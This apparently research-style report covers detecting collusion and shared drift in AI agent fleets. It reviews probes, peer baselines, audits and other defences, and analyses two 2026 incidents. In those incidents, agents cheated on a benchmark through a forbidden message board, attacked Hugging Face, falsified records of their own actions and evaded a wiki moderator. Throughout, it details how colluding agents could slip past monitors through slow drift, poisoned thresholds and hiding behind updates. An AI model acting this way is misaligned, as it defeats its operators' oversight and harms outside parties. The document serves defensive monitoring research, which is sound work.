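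A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from refusers. Its AUC was 0.46, and guessing scores 0.5. Mohsin and Rahman also built their own version of AcMAS, because its code was not public, and counted how many agents of each kind it flagged:

| Kind of agent | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that received the instruction and refused | 85% |
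| Agents that coordinated honestly in private | 76% |
| Ordinary honest agents | 19% |

Suppose a planted document reaches 300 agents in a fleet of 1,000, and half of those 300 obey it while the other half refuse. At these rates, the detector would flag about 132 agents that obeyed, 128 that refused and 133 that never saw the document. Only about a third of the flagged agents would be doing anything wrong. If the operator then removed all the flagged agents from the baseline, it would lose most of the agents that had resisted the attack.

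After training on refusers and the other look-alikes, the probe caught 86% of attempted collusion with a false alarm rate of 1%, and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But it relied mostly on the instruction and the note about refusing. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and kept the agents' public replies, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In similar tests with two other models and with the programming task, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the probe also picked up some other signal.

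To isolate the decision to collude, another experiment gave every agent the same instruction and let each choose whether to follow it. A probe trained on these choices separated agents that colluded from those that refused with an AUC of 0.98 in unseen scenarios. But when used as a monitor, its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and more training examples did not help.

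Detecting an instruction is still useful when an operator cannot otherwise see that its agents have received one. The probe also responded to a collusive goal that the team had trained into the model, even though these agents had received no instruction. It distinguished them from agents trained on honest replies with an AUC of 0.995. The alarm threshold transferred badly, though. It was meant to give 1% false alarms, but it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups, along with every group that had the hidden goal.

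Reading what the agents wrote was a poor substitute. In 57% of the attempts on committees, no colluder publicly argued for the colluding group's preferred option before the vote. A program given each member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. After the vote, checking for votes for the colluders' option gave an AUC of 0.99, so a detector tested at that point may only be detecting the vote's result.

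Mohsin and Rahman also tested rules for combining scores when the number of colluders is unknown. One of them, a scan statistic, tries every possible group of suspects C and looks for the largest value of

(average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|),

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents on each side. With three colluders at 5 and one honest agent at 1, the scan picks the right three and gives them a score of 3.46, while Deception Split gives only 2. It still needs somebody outside the group for comparison. Depending on the size of the coalition, the scan caught between 70% and 91% of attempts, and did worst against the rare coalitions of seven agents out of eight. The highest-score rule caught at least 82% at every size from two to seven.

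### How contaminated records spoil an alarm threshold

A shift shared by the whole group can also lower the detection rate of a probe with a fixed threshold. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, its detection rate fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of the loss came from all the agents' scores falling together, which also cut false alarms almost to zero. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

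A reset requires recent records free of collusion, because even a small amount can distort the threshold. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of recent episodes exceed it. If 2% of those episodes involve collusion and score above all the honest ones, the threshold falls in the middle of the colluding scores, and the monitor misses half of the colluding episodes. If 10% involve collusion, it misses 90% of them. The breakdown point of this kind of threshold is only 1%, compared with 50% for a median. An operator who protects the baseline but sets the threshold from unchecked live data therefore leaves the threshold open to poisoning, even though it is the easier of the two to poison.

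### Detection across organisations

A platform cannot use probes if it has no access to the internals of its customers' models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this case. The detector uses only messages, tool calls and their timing, which may be available for only some of the agents.

The detector combines five kinds of evidence. It estimates how much an agent's messages reveal about later outcomes, such as which supplier wins a contract. It compares their wording with ordinary text, and looks for unusual timing and unusual patterns of tool calls. Finally, it shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether agents and outcomes are more strongly associated under the real identities than under the shuffled ones.

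The shuffling test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, so an operator would need to shuffle only among agents that do the same work. The alarm threshold comes from episodes that must be free of collusion, for the reason given above. Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works, and the published scores are placeholders.

The main contribution so far is a theoretical limit on detection. Below a certain rate of hidden communication, a detector that uses only outward behaviour can do no better than chance. This seriously limits the detection of baseline poisoning, because a group needs very little communication to shift a norm. Agents that already have a plan may only need a signal to start, and agents that all read the same planted document may not need to communicate at all.

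But the limit applies only to finding the hidden messages. The shift still appears in the logs, since all 64 agents move in the same direction, from 10 to 20 outside writes an hour. When agents send few messages, a monitor probably has a better chance of finding their similar actions than the messages.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

A group's norm can also shift without anyone planning it, when agents copy a way of cheating from one another. A simple calculation shows how widely the cheating would have to spread before a peer baseline failed to detect it.

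Assume, purely for illustration, that 40% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheat too, compared with 2% of the others. If a share x of the agents has a cheating neighbour, the share that cheats is

0.4x + 0.02(1 − x).

Suppose cheating raises an agent's outside writes from 10 to 20 an hour, as in the running example. When about 12% of agents have a cheating neighbour, 6.4% of the fleet cheats, which is enough to defeat an alarm based on the mean and standard deviation. An alarm based on the median would not fail until about 58% of agents had a cheating neighbour. The real threshold would depend on how much the cheating changed the measures the monitor tracks.

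If cheating spread this way at the assumed rates, agents with a cheating neighbour would cheat 20 times as often as those without one. A monitor that records which agents work together could therefore look for clusters of changed behaviour around the first agents to change. A monitor that pools data from the whole fleet loses the information needed to find these clusters.

### Different models that make the same mistakes

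Using several models in one fleet should make it less likely that all the agents change together, but it helps less than one might hope because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

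Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But large, accurate models, which operators are most likely to choose, made highly correlated errors even across providers. A mixed fleet therefore has fewer effectively independent agents than its list of models suggests.

This also affects the search for colluders. Suppose two models both get ten independent questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to each. If wrong answers were random, the chance that all ten answers match would be about 1 in 59,000, which looks like strong evidence of collusion. With a 60% chance of agreement on each question, it is about 1 in 165. About six of every 1,000 honest pairs would then match on all ten, so the null model has to use the measured rate of agreement.

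## Two 2026 incidents in which many agents misbehaved together

Most of these experiments involved fewer than 100 agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them attacked another company. The 1,200 were at most 6% of the agents OpenAI had launched. But more than 90% of the 533 agents on the board as the attack spread joined in, so a monitor's chance of detecting the misbehavior would have depended heavily on which agents it compared them with.

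A few weeks earlier, agents that called themselves OpenAI models had left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. An error in the first statistical test of the wiki's records produced what looked like strong evidence of coordination.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Starting on July 7, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal system. They came to believe Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold clues about how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

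Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. The table compares the number of agents on the board with a fleet of 20,000, the smallest that fits the phrase "tens of thousands".

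| Time | Agents on the board | Share of 20,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 0.3% |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 | 0.4% |
| July 11, as the attack spread | 533 | 2.7% |
| Total by July 13, including agents that had stopped | About 1,200 | 6% |

Some of this growth came from further sets of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11. The attack spread faster than the board did. Early on July 11, an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% that day.

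Comparing each agent with its own past behaviour might have exposed such a sudden change. But agents that found the board during the attack joined in very quickly, so a newly launched one would have had little or no record of normal behaviour to compare with.

The misbehaviour had several overlapping causes. About 95% of the attackers ran the same research model, many faced an impossible task, and they read one another's messages. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. METR did not check these labels closely, but they suggest that a detector looking for orders to collude would have missed most of the agents that joined.

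A detector looking for lockstep behaviour would also have had trouble. The attackers shared a target but often specialised in different parts of the work, so their actions were less alike. The clearest case of lockstep came early on July 12, when a large fraction of the board's agents stopped at the same moment. This was probably innocent, since METR thinks an outside process shut them down.

The count of 1,200 is fairly reliable. OpenAI supplied a set of transcripts chosen by a simple search for traces of the board. To check how complete the set was, METR's team sampled 100 messages and linked 99 of them to an agent in the set. The count of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on classifications by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attackers ran on. METR could check only part of that model's work, and OpenAI withheld some quantitative details about the launches.

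### How the choice of peer group changes the result

METR does not report testing a peer-comparison monitor on this fleet, and its remit did not include assessing how well safeguards worked. The figures below are therefore inferences about what such a monitor would have faced.

The natural way to narrow the peer group is by task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Neither investigation reported what share of the agents given these tasks used the board. If OpenAI spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved one. In that case, at most 27% of them used the board, which is the share if all 1,200 board users had unsolved tasks.

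The next table applies the alarms from the running example, assuming that misbehaving agents double their rate on some measure from 10 to 20 an hour. At that rate, they go undetected by the mean-based alarm when they make up 6.4% of all agents, and by the median-based alarm when they make up 24%.

| Peer group | Misbehaving agents | Share | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Median + 3 MADs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
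| All 20,000 agents | 700 attackers | 3.5% | Caught | Caught |
| All 20,000 agents | 1,200 board users | 6% | Just caught | Caught |
| 4,400 agents with unsolved tasks | Up to 700 attackers | Up to 16% | Missed at 16% | Caught |
| 4,400 agents with unsolved tasks | Up to 1,200 board users | Up to 27% | Missed at 27% | Missed at 27% |
| 533 agents on the board on July 11 | Over 480 attackers | Over 90% | Missed | Missed |

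The estimates for unsolved tasks depend heavily on the assumptions. ExploitGym's creators think that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which would make the board users' share at most 15% to 20%. With 50,000 agents and OpenAI's figure of 22%, it would be at most 11%. These shares are all still high enough to defeat the mean-based alarm. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board, so the share was probably higher among agents with long runs and unsolved tasks.

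Only the last group clearly has a bad majority. A monitor that forms peer groups automatically might group the users of a forbidden message board together, though no operator would do so deliberately. In the card fraud study by Weston and colleagues, each account's peers were the 100 accounts with the most similar histories. Agents that had spent two days reading and writing on the same board would have had similar histories, so their 100 peers could have been almost entirely other board users. The few agents that stayed out of the attack would then have looked abnormal, rather than the ones that took part.

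The share also depends on when the monitor measures it. The table's denominator is every agent launched, but some agents had much smaller budgets than others and would have finished sooner. If only 3,000 agents had still been running on July 11, the 533 on the board would have been 18% of those running.

A baseline built from actions instead of agents would have been much more contaminated. The part of the shared system that held the board contained about 20 million entries by July 19. About 1.2 million followed the board's naming convention, and METR estimates that over 90% of the others related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. A monitor trained on those entries as examples of normal use would have been trained mostly on cheating, even if a small minority of agents produced it. METR's count also leaves out agents that never used the board. Some of the entries may have come from them,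 so the share of the fleet that was cheating in some way could have been well above 6%.

### Warnings, old records and altered logs

A fixed rule would have been simpler than any comparison with peers. These agents were not supposed to communicate at all, so the first message broke the rules regardless of what the other agents were doing.

OpenAI did receive warnings. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an earlier version of the board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. Heavy agent activity then caused an outage on July 4, and the rebuild happened to erase the board. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7 and did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20. A more sensitive monitor might have made little difference,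 because the people who received the early alarms did not recognise how serious the activity was.

Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, so a baseline frozen in June would also have included unauthorised communication. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed this change.

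METR found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently in small tests. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. The two organizations may have examined different logs or runs. Agents that can alter their logs can shift a baseline without changing their behaviour, which removes one of the advantages a defender has over a website dealing with fake reviews.

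### The German wiki

The second incident began before the first but became public after it. On September 4, 2026, independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective described how agents had used DSEWiki, a German site for software developers, to share answers to timed research tasks. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks.

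*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline of the posts. Agents began posting collections of links on May 24, and a volunteer moderator started deleting them on June 2. Activity rose sharply on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and dropped to zero on June 22. A final burst followed on July 1 and 2.

OpenAI has confirmed less about the wiki than about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges in general terms "rare cases" in which agents in training had found unofficial ways to collaborate. When Reuters reported on the wiki, a spokesperson denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. That denial, which Willison quotes, does not establish whose agents they were.

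Other evidence also suggests that the agents were OpenAI's. They identified themselves as its models, and Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Fortune (2026) described the agents as OpenAI's, while Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) more cautiously described them as "believed to be OpenAI's".

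The 3,700 names do not give the number of agents, because one agent can sign with several names and several agents can use the same one. METR matched names on the Hugging Face board to transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to one agent, although one agent accidentally impersonated another. The wiki's public records do not allow this check. The total number of agents OpenAI was running at the time is also unknown, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share was involved.

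On the wiki, however, the agents were nearly the whole population. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, but it received about 1,900 a day in the busiest week. A monitor that compared the wiki's current users with one another would have treated the agents as normal and probably flagged the moderator, who at one point was deleting about 100 pages a day. Comparing current traffic with the previous year's would have exposed the agents almost immediately.

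### A test that could only find coordination

The researchers published their data, which let others measure the coordination. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed 13,692 revisions under 3,102 names, treating each name as an agent. The paper is unusually useful because it documents four kinds of error in its own first analysis.

The most serious error was in the test for coordination. Murtuza looked for pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many came from different agents. A permutation test shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times to find out how often chance would produce such a high count. The first version of the test kept only pairs by different agents before shuffling, so all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents and no shuffle could produce a higher count.

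For example, a page with two edits by A and then one by B has three pairs of edits: A–A, A–B and A–B. The faulty method discards the first pair, so 100% of the remaining pairs are by different agents. If a shuffle changes the order to A, B, A, those two remaining pairs become A–A and B–A, and only one is by different agents. The real order therefore always scores at least as high as any shuffled one, whether or not anybody coordinated.

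The test returned a p-value of about 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 2,000 shuffles (1/2,001). Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of pairs by different agents equalled the total number of pairs.

The corrected test collected the pairs without using the names. Among agents with at least five edits, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs, or 88.6%, came from different agents. This was significantly less than expected by chance, which indicates that edits by the same agent clustered together. Murtuza attributes this mainly to single agents building long pages of links over several consecutive edits.

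This is weak evidence against coordination, because the test had almost no chance of detecting it. The 27,162 pairs came from 606 agents with 6,467 edits. If all the agents had been equally active, random shuffling would have produced only about 40 same-agent pairs, so over 99.8% of pairs would have come from different agents. Even perfect alternation between agents could hardly have exceeded that share. The actual data contained 3,110 same-agent pairs, which ordinary editing sessions can easily explain. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power.

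The null model was also unrealistic because it shuffled names across the whole period, even though an agent on a short timed task could edit only while it was running. Shuffling names only among agents active at the same time would be a fairer comparison. A monitor should compare agents during their job's working hours for the same reason.

### Messages, labels and popular pages

The content of the posts gives much better evidence of coordination. Murtuza first searched for ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found only 33 revisions. The agents used a different vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort", "confirmed" and task-round numbers. A search based on these terms matched 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of the total.

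Murtuza checked a sample of 132 matches and found at least one of the stronger terms in each, so stray symbols in web addresses probably did not cause many of the matches. But the check used much the same vocabulary as the search, and it did not measure how many messages the search missed. The 31.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much of the wiki's activity used the language of message-passing, rather than an exact rate of collusion.

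A second error came from giving each revision only one label. The program tried its rules in order and stopped at the first match. A broad rule for "coordination" matched any revision to a page that a different agent had edited within the previous day, so most revisions got that label before the program tried the rules for rarer categories. Four of those categories, including attempts to restore deleted pages, ended up with no revisions. Murtuza fixed this by letting each revision have several labels. An AI agent's action can also be both routine and suspicious, so a monitor that gives each action only one label can miss the rarer signal.

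Murtuza also erred at first by removing the wiki's front page and seven other general pages from the whole analysis. Including them in the pair test raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, which would have let a few pages dominate the test. The front page alone had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. But it was also where the agents and the moderator fought hardest, and the moderator restored it at least nine times. The corrected analysis excludes the eight pages only from the pair test.

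### Why an activity filter removed the agents that mattered

The remaining error was a set of faults in preparing and linking the data. The most relevant one for fleet monitoring was a filter in Murtuza's first analysis that removed agents with few edits before the search for suspicious behaviour. Analysts often drop low-activity accounts because a few actions are weak evidence of an account's habits. Weston and colleagues, for example, kept only card accounts with more than 80 transactions.

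On the wiki, most names appeared only briefly. A filter that required five edits and excluded the general pages kept 606 of 3,102 names and 47% of the revisions. It did the most harm to the search for agents that restored pages the moderator had deleted. The corrected data link 62 such restorations to 53 names. An agent could restore a page and never return under that name, so a filter based on activity would tend to remove these agents.

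Moving the filter to a later stage did not solve the problem by itself, because two other faults also produced plausible-looking zeros. The files recorded page names in two formats, so the program failed to match any of 5,217 deletions to a page's history. Fixing this matched 3,969 of them. The program was also searching for a "recreate" event type that the data did not contain, although another column already linked restorations to deletions.

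The restorations show that agents persisted under many names against one moderator, but they do not prove that the agents planned them together. Murtuza also found that pages received on average 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, and suggests that deletion discouraged the agents. That may be partly right, but activity across the wiki stopped on June 22, so pages deleted shortly before then would have stopped receiving edits anyway.

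Data from a single site can also make an active agent look almost inactive. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of the agents on 12 more websites, and activity before and after the period they first described. An agent with one edit on DSEWiki may have posted many times elsewhere. A company monitoring its own fleet could avoid this by combining each agent's records across sites, and by grouping short-lived agents by the model, task or launch they came from instead of discarding them.

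## Proposed defences for agent fleets and what each assumes

Nobody has published a defence that stops every kind of shared shift, and researchers have tested few of the proposals on real fleets. But the proposals fail in different circumstances, so an operator can combine them. Random audits look particularly efficient. If audits always recognise misbehaviour, 11 clean audits are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a group of misbehaving agents large enough to evade the median-based alarm. The hardest case is an ordinary model update, because it can shift every agent's behaviour at once, just as an attack would.

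### The AEBA draft

The most specific published design is AEBA. Sharif posted it in April 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An August revision left the text on baselines and threats unchanged. AEBA is one person's work in progress, not a standard, and the draft reports no tests.

Under AEBA, the software that runs an agent (its host) records every action. Each record carries a sequence number, a cryptographic signature and a hash of the agent's previous record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that record. Editing or deleting record 14 breaks the link from record 15. But the chain cannot reveal an action that the host never recorded. Sharif also lets agents sign their own records, and an agent that holds its own key can sign a false record. Since METR found agents falsifying records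 of their own actions, letting only the host sign would be safer.

A recognised authority signs each peer group's membership list, along with the group's purpose and an expiry date. An outsider can't join just by claiming to belong, and a burst of new identities from one keyholder triggers an alarm.

The monitor keeps a short-term baseline covering about 24 hours and a long-term one covering about 90 days. It scores behaviour against both and raises an alarm when the two diverge significantly, which is meant to catch an attacker who shifts an agent's baseline gradually. Sharif also proposes comparing each agent with its peers, because poisoning one agent's record leaves its peers' records intact.

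That safeguard fails if the whole group drifts together. Suppose every agent adds 0.1 outside writes to its hourly rate each day. The 90-day average then lags about 4.45 writes per hour behind the current rate for as long as the drift continues. After 90 days, neither baseline contains any data from before the drift. Once the drift stops, the two baselines converge at the new level within 90 days.

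Sharif does not specify how large a divergence must be to count as significant. If the alarm goes off at a gap of 1 write an hour, agents can raise their hourly rate by about 0.022 writes each day without triggering it, and go from 10 to 20 writes an hour in about 15 months. A smaller gap would slow them further, but even a gap of 1 would cause false alarms at a company whose workload grew by more than about 7% a month.

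Signed membership does not protect against genuine members that collude. If colluders make up just over 24% of a group and spread their change in behaviour over 15 months, each passes both the check against its own history and a median-based check against its peers. The peer check could be even weaker, because Sharif leaves the scoring formula to whoever builds the monitor. For example, the baseline record includes the 99th percentile, and an alarm set at that value would fail once slightly more than 1% of the group had shifted.

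### A frozen reference

A frozen baseline cannot drift, but this defence assumes that the baseline is clean when the operator records it and that honest behaviour changes little afterwards. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of measurements for a baseline, and any misbehaviour during those weeks becomes part of it.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes stricter checks for AI agents at financial institutions. Each agent's reference is the average of its written reasoning over 50 to 500 test runs, depending on how risky the agent is. People must approve at least 10% of these runs by hand, which means at least 50 runs for the riskiest agents. Copies of one agent doing the same job could probably share a reference, so the work need not grow with the fleet.

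Their simulation also shows how easily an operator can set the alarm threshold wrongly. The monitor compares the average of 500 test runs with the average of the latest 100 real runs. A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 test runs in half and measure how much the two averages differ. But an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250, so this threshold is too low. It flagged about 90% of normal agents in the riskiest tier instead of the intended 5%. Drawing samples of the sizes the monitor compares fixed the problem, though this was tested only on synthetic data.

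Evidence on how quickly a frozen reference goes out of date is mixed. *Facade* (2024) describes a Google system for detecting insider threats that worked about as well with a year-old model, despite frequent reorganisations and changes of role. But Xu and colleagues' reference flagged every honest agent as soon as the work changed. Employees mostly change their habits at different times, whereas a model update can change a whole fleet's behaviour in a day. Besides raising false alarms, detectors that fail to adapt also miss more attacks, according to *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025).

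Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how 16 public model updates affected a frozen probe that flags harmful prompts from a model's activations. The probe's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 10 of 18 tests, the update at least doubled the false alarm rate, and in the worst case the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test, the false alarm rate fell by about 95%, but the probe also caught fewer harmful prompts, 36.5% of them, down from 73.8%.

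The AUC barely changed in any of these tests, because the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. But the scores had shifted relative to the threshold, so an operator who checks only the AUC after an update would miss the damage. Most of the damage came from updates that turned a raw base model into an assistant. In the set where most updates replaced one assistant model with another, which is closer to what a fleet operator would face, 3 of 9 tests showed damage, though the two sets also differed in other ways.

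Resetting the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 1%. But the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores in the store. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the store, the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful ones. Stored examples therefore need as much protection as the reference.

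Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controls the update. In three of five attempts on one category of harmful prompt, the attacker cut detection without triggering either of two checks that need no new labelled data. Testing on a separate set of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, revealed the loss every time. This supports keeping a private set of bad examples, but Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attacks' results, and no attacker had tried to evade it.

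### Signed change records and staged release

AEBA partly addresses the problem of legitimate updates by requiring a signed record of every change to an agent's code, model or dependencies. An abrupt shift in behaviour without such a record triggers an alarm. The signature shows only that somebody authorised the update, so a shift that follows a recorded update could still be an attack. Colluders can wait for a genuine update and change their behaviour at the same time.

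Some updates also leave no record. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note that providers can change a hosted model without changing its name or version. In their small manual trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one of them the next. They suspect a silent change by the provider, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

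Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending every affected agent after a version change, discarding its reference and certifying a new one before the agent resumes work. This is safe, but a single vendor release could stop a whole fleet.

Staged release avoids that outage. Chishti and colleagues propose testing each new version on the operator's own high-risk tasks and blocking it until it meets written standards. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends moving from simulation to a limited pilot and then to full use.

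A pilot also gives the operator a prediction to check. Suppose an operator updates 100 randomly chosen agents in a fleet of 1,000, and these then average 14 outside writes an hour while the rest still average 10. The update seems to add 4 writes an hour, with a standard error of about 0.2 if agents vary independently. Once every agent has the update, the fleet should average about 14. An average of 15 would need another explanation, such as 10% of the agents each adding 10 writes an hour and using the update to hide the increase.

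Colluders can defeat this check if they also act during the pilot. A random pilot group would contain about the same share of colluders as the fleet, so the measured effect would be 5 instead of 4 and the later average of 15 would look normal. Starting the release with agents the operator has already checked prevents this. But staging requires the operator to run two versions side by side, and it delays urgent security fixes for most agents.

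The operator can also give both versions the same fixed set of requests. *RADE* (2026) measures

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A difference is not necessarily a fault, but it gives reviewers a list of requests to inspect. Because models vary from run to run, the operator also needs a null test, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples from the same model. If a version disagrees with itself on 4% of requests, a 5% disagreement between versions is little evidence of a real change.

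### Control agents

A trusted seed for a fleet could be a group of control agents, copies that the operator runs on the same kind of work with checked inputs and no contact with the other agents. A legitimate change in workload shifts the behaviour of the controls and the fleet together, so comparing the fleet with the controls causes fewer false alarms than comparing it with a frozen record.

A small control group is useful. With 25 independent controls, the standard error of their average is 0.4 writes an hour. Three standard errors is 1.2 writes an hour, which is how much the fleet average would rise if 12% of agents went from 10 to 20. Detecting the same change in 6.4% of agents, which is enough to defeat the alarm based on the mean and standard deviation, takes about 88 controls.

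The method assumes that attackers cannot reach the control agents and that the controls do representative work. The second condition is hard to meet because a control cannot email a customer whom another agent is already helping. It would have to work in a simulation or take over some real customers. The operator also needs controls for each kind of job. A harmful update would change the controls' behaviour along with that of the rest of the fleet, so some controls should stay on the old version for a while.

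### Changing how much each agent counts

A monitor can give each operator or model lineage (a model and the versions derived from it) an equal share of the baseline, however many agents it has. The median-based alarm can then withstand one compromised lineage out of five, which supplies 20% of the baseline, but one out of four supplies 25%, which is slightly too much. An alarm based on the mean and standard deviation would need 16 lineages, more than most fleets are likely to have.

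Giving each lineage an equal share of the baseline can also increase an attacker's influence. If one of five lineages has only 50 of the fleet's 1,000 agents, an attacker who compromises it controls 20% of the weighted baseline, compared with 5% of an unweighted one.

This defence works only if the lineages are independent and the operator can identify them. Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion between language models that set prices. But Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make similar mistakes even when they come from different providers. Idowu and colleagues also warn that identities are easy to change, since a developer whose "Model A" has a bad record can alter it by 1% and release it as "Model A.1". A platform would therefore have to decide how much a model must change before it counts as new.

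Robust estimates such as the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) take very little computation, but they fail when most agents in the group change their behaviour, whether through collusion or because of an update. They may also flag honest agents that have unusual jobs.

### Limiting and watching the baseline's movement

An operator can cap how fast the alarm threshold may rise. With a cap of 0.1 writes per day, raising the threshold from 16 to 20 writes takes at least 40 days. The cap has to apply to the threshold, not just the mean, because colluding agents also raise the threshold by widening the spread.

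A daily cap only delays a patient attacker, so the operator should also limit how far the threshold can move in total between human reviews. If it can rise by at most 2 writes without approval, agents at 20 writes will always trigger the alarm. However, a legitimate jump to 20 will also set off alarms across the fleet until a reviewer responds. The limit has no effect if reviewers approve every request.

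A defence can also raise an alarm when the baseline itself moves. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) tests this on a council of language models that answer questions together. The system learns each member's pattern of errors from a recent window of labelled questions, and the alarm measures how much those patterns change between windows. Two clean windows differed by 0.033 through chance. When hostile behaviour filled 10% of the newer window, the difference was 0.036, barely more than the chance difference. At 20% it was 0.074, and at 100% it was 0.358.

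This kind of alarm seems good at catching large, sudden changes. It can miss slow ones if it only compares each window with the one before, so an operator should also compare the latest window with a much older one. A similarity test can then help show which agents moved together.

### Written rules

A monitor can also judge each agent's actions against a written description of its job, which colluders cannot shift. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tests a language-model monitor that reads the full record of an agent's run and a profile of the agent's purpose, permitted workflows and limits. The monitor's AUC was 94.9% with both, 10.6 points lower with only the record, and 5.2 points lower when the agent's raw instructions replaced the profile.

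The test assumed that the user's request was trustworthy, which it might not be in practice. Rules also work only for misconduct that somebody anticipated and that is visible in one agent's actions. If 64 agents each send 10 extra emails an hour and their profiles allow it, none breaks a rule. In the Hugging Face case, a clear rule existed, but staff still let the run continue after an alarm.

### Random audits that ignore the baseline

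An audit examines a randomly chosen agent's actions directly, so colluders cannot escape it by moving the norm. If a share p of agents misbehave and an audit always recognises it, the chance that n audits all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding at least one misbehaving agent with probability C therefore takes

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

If 5% of agents misbehave, 59 audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan checks on whether researchers understand work that AI did for them. At a 5% failure rate, it requires 45 audits for 90% detection and 90 for 99%. At a 1% rate, 99% detection takes 459 audits, according to *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026).

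Audits and peer comparison complement each other. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, 59 audits have only a 6% chance of including a lone misbehaving agent, but peer comparison can readily catch that agent. Auditors can easily find a group large enough to hide from peer comparison. If 6.4% of the fleet were colluding, 46 audits would find at least one colluder with 95% probability, and if 24% were, 11 would be enough.

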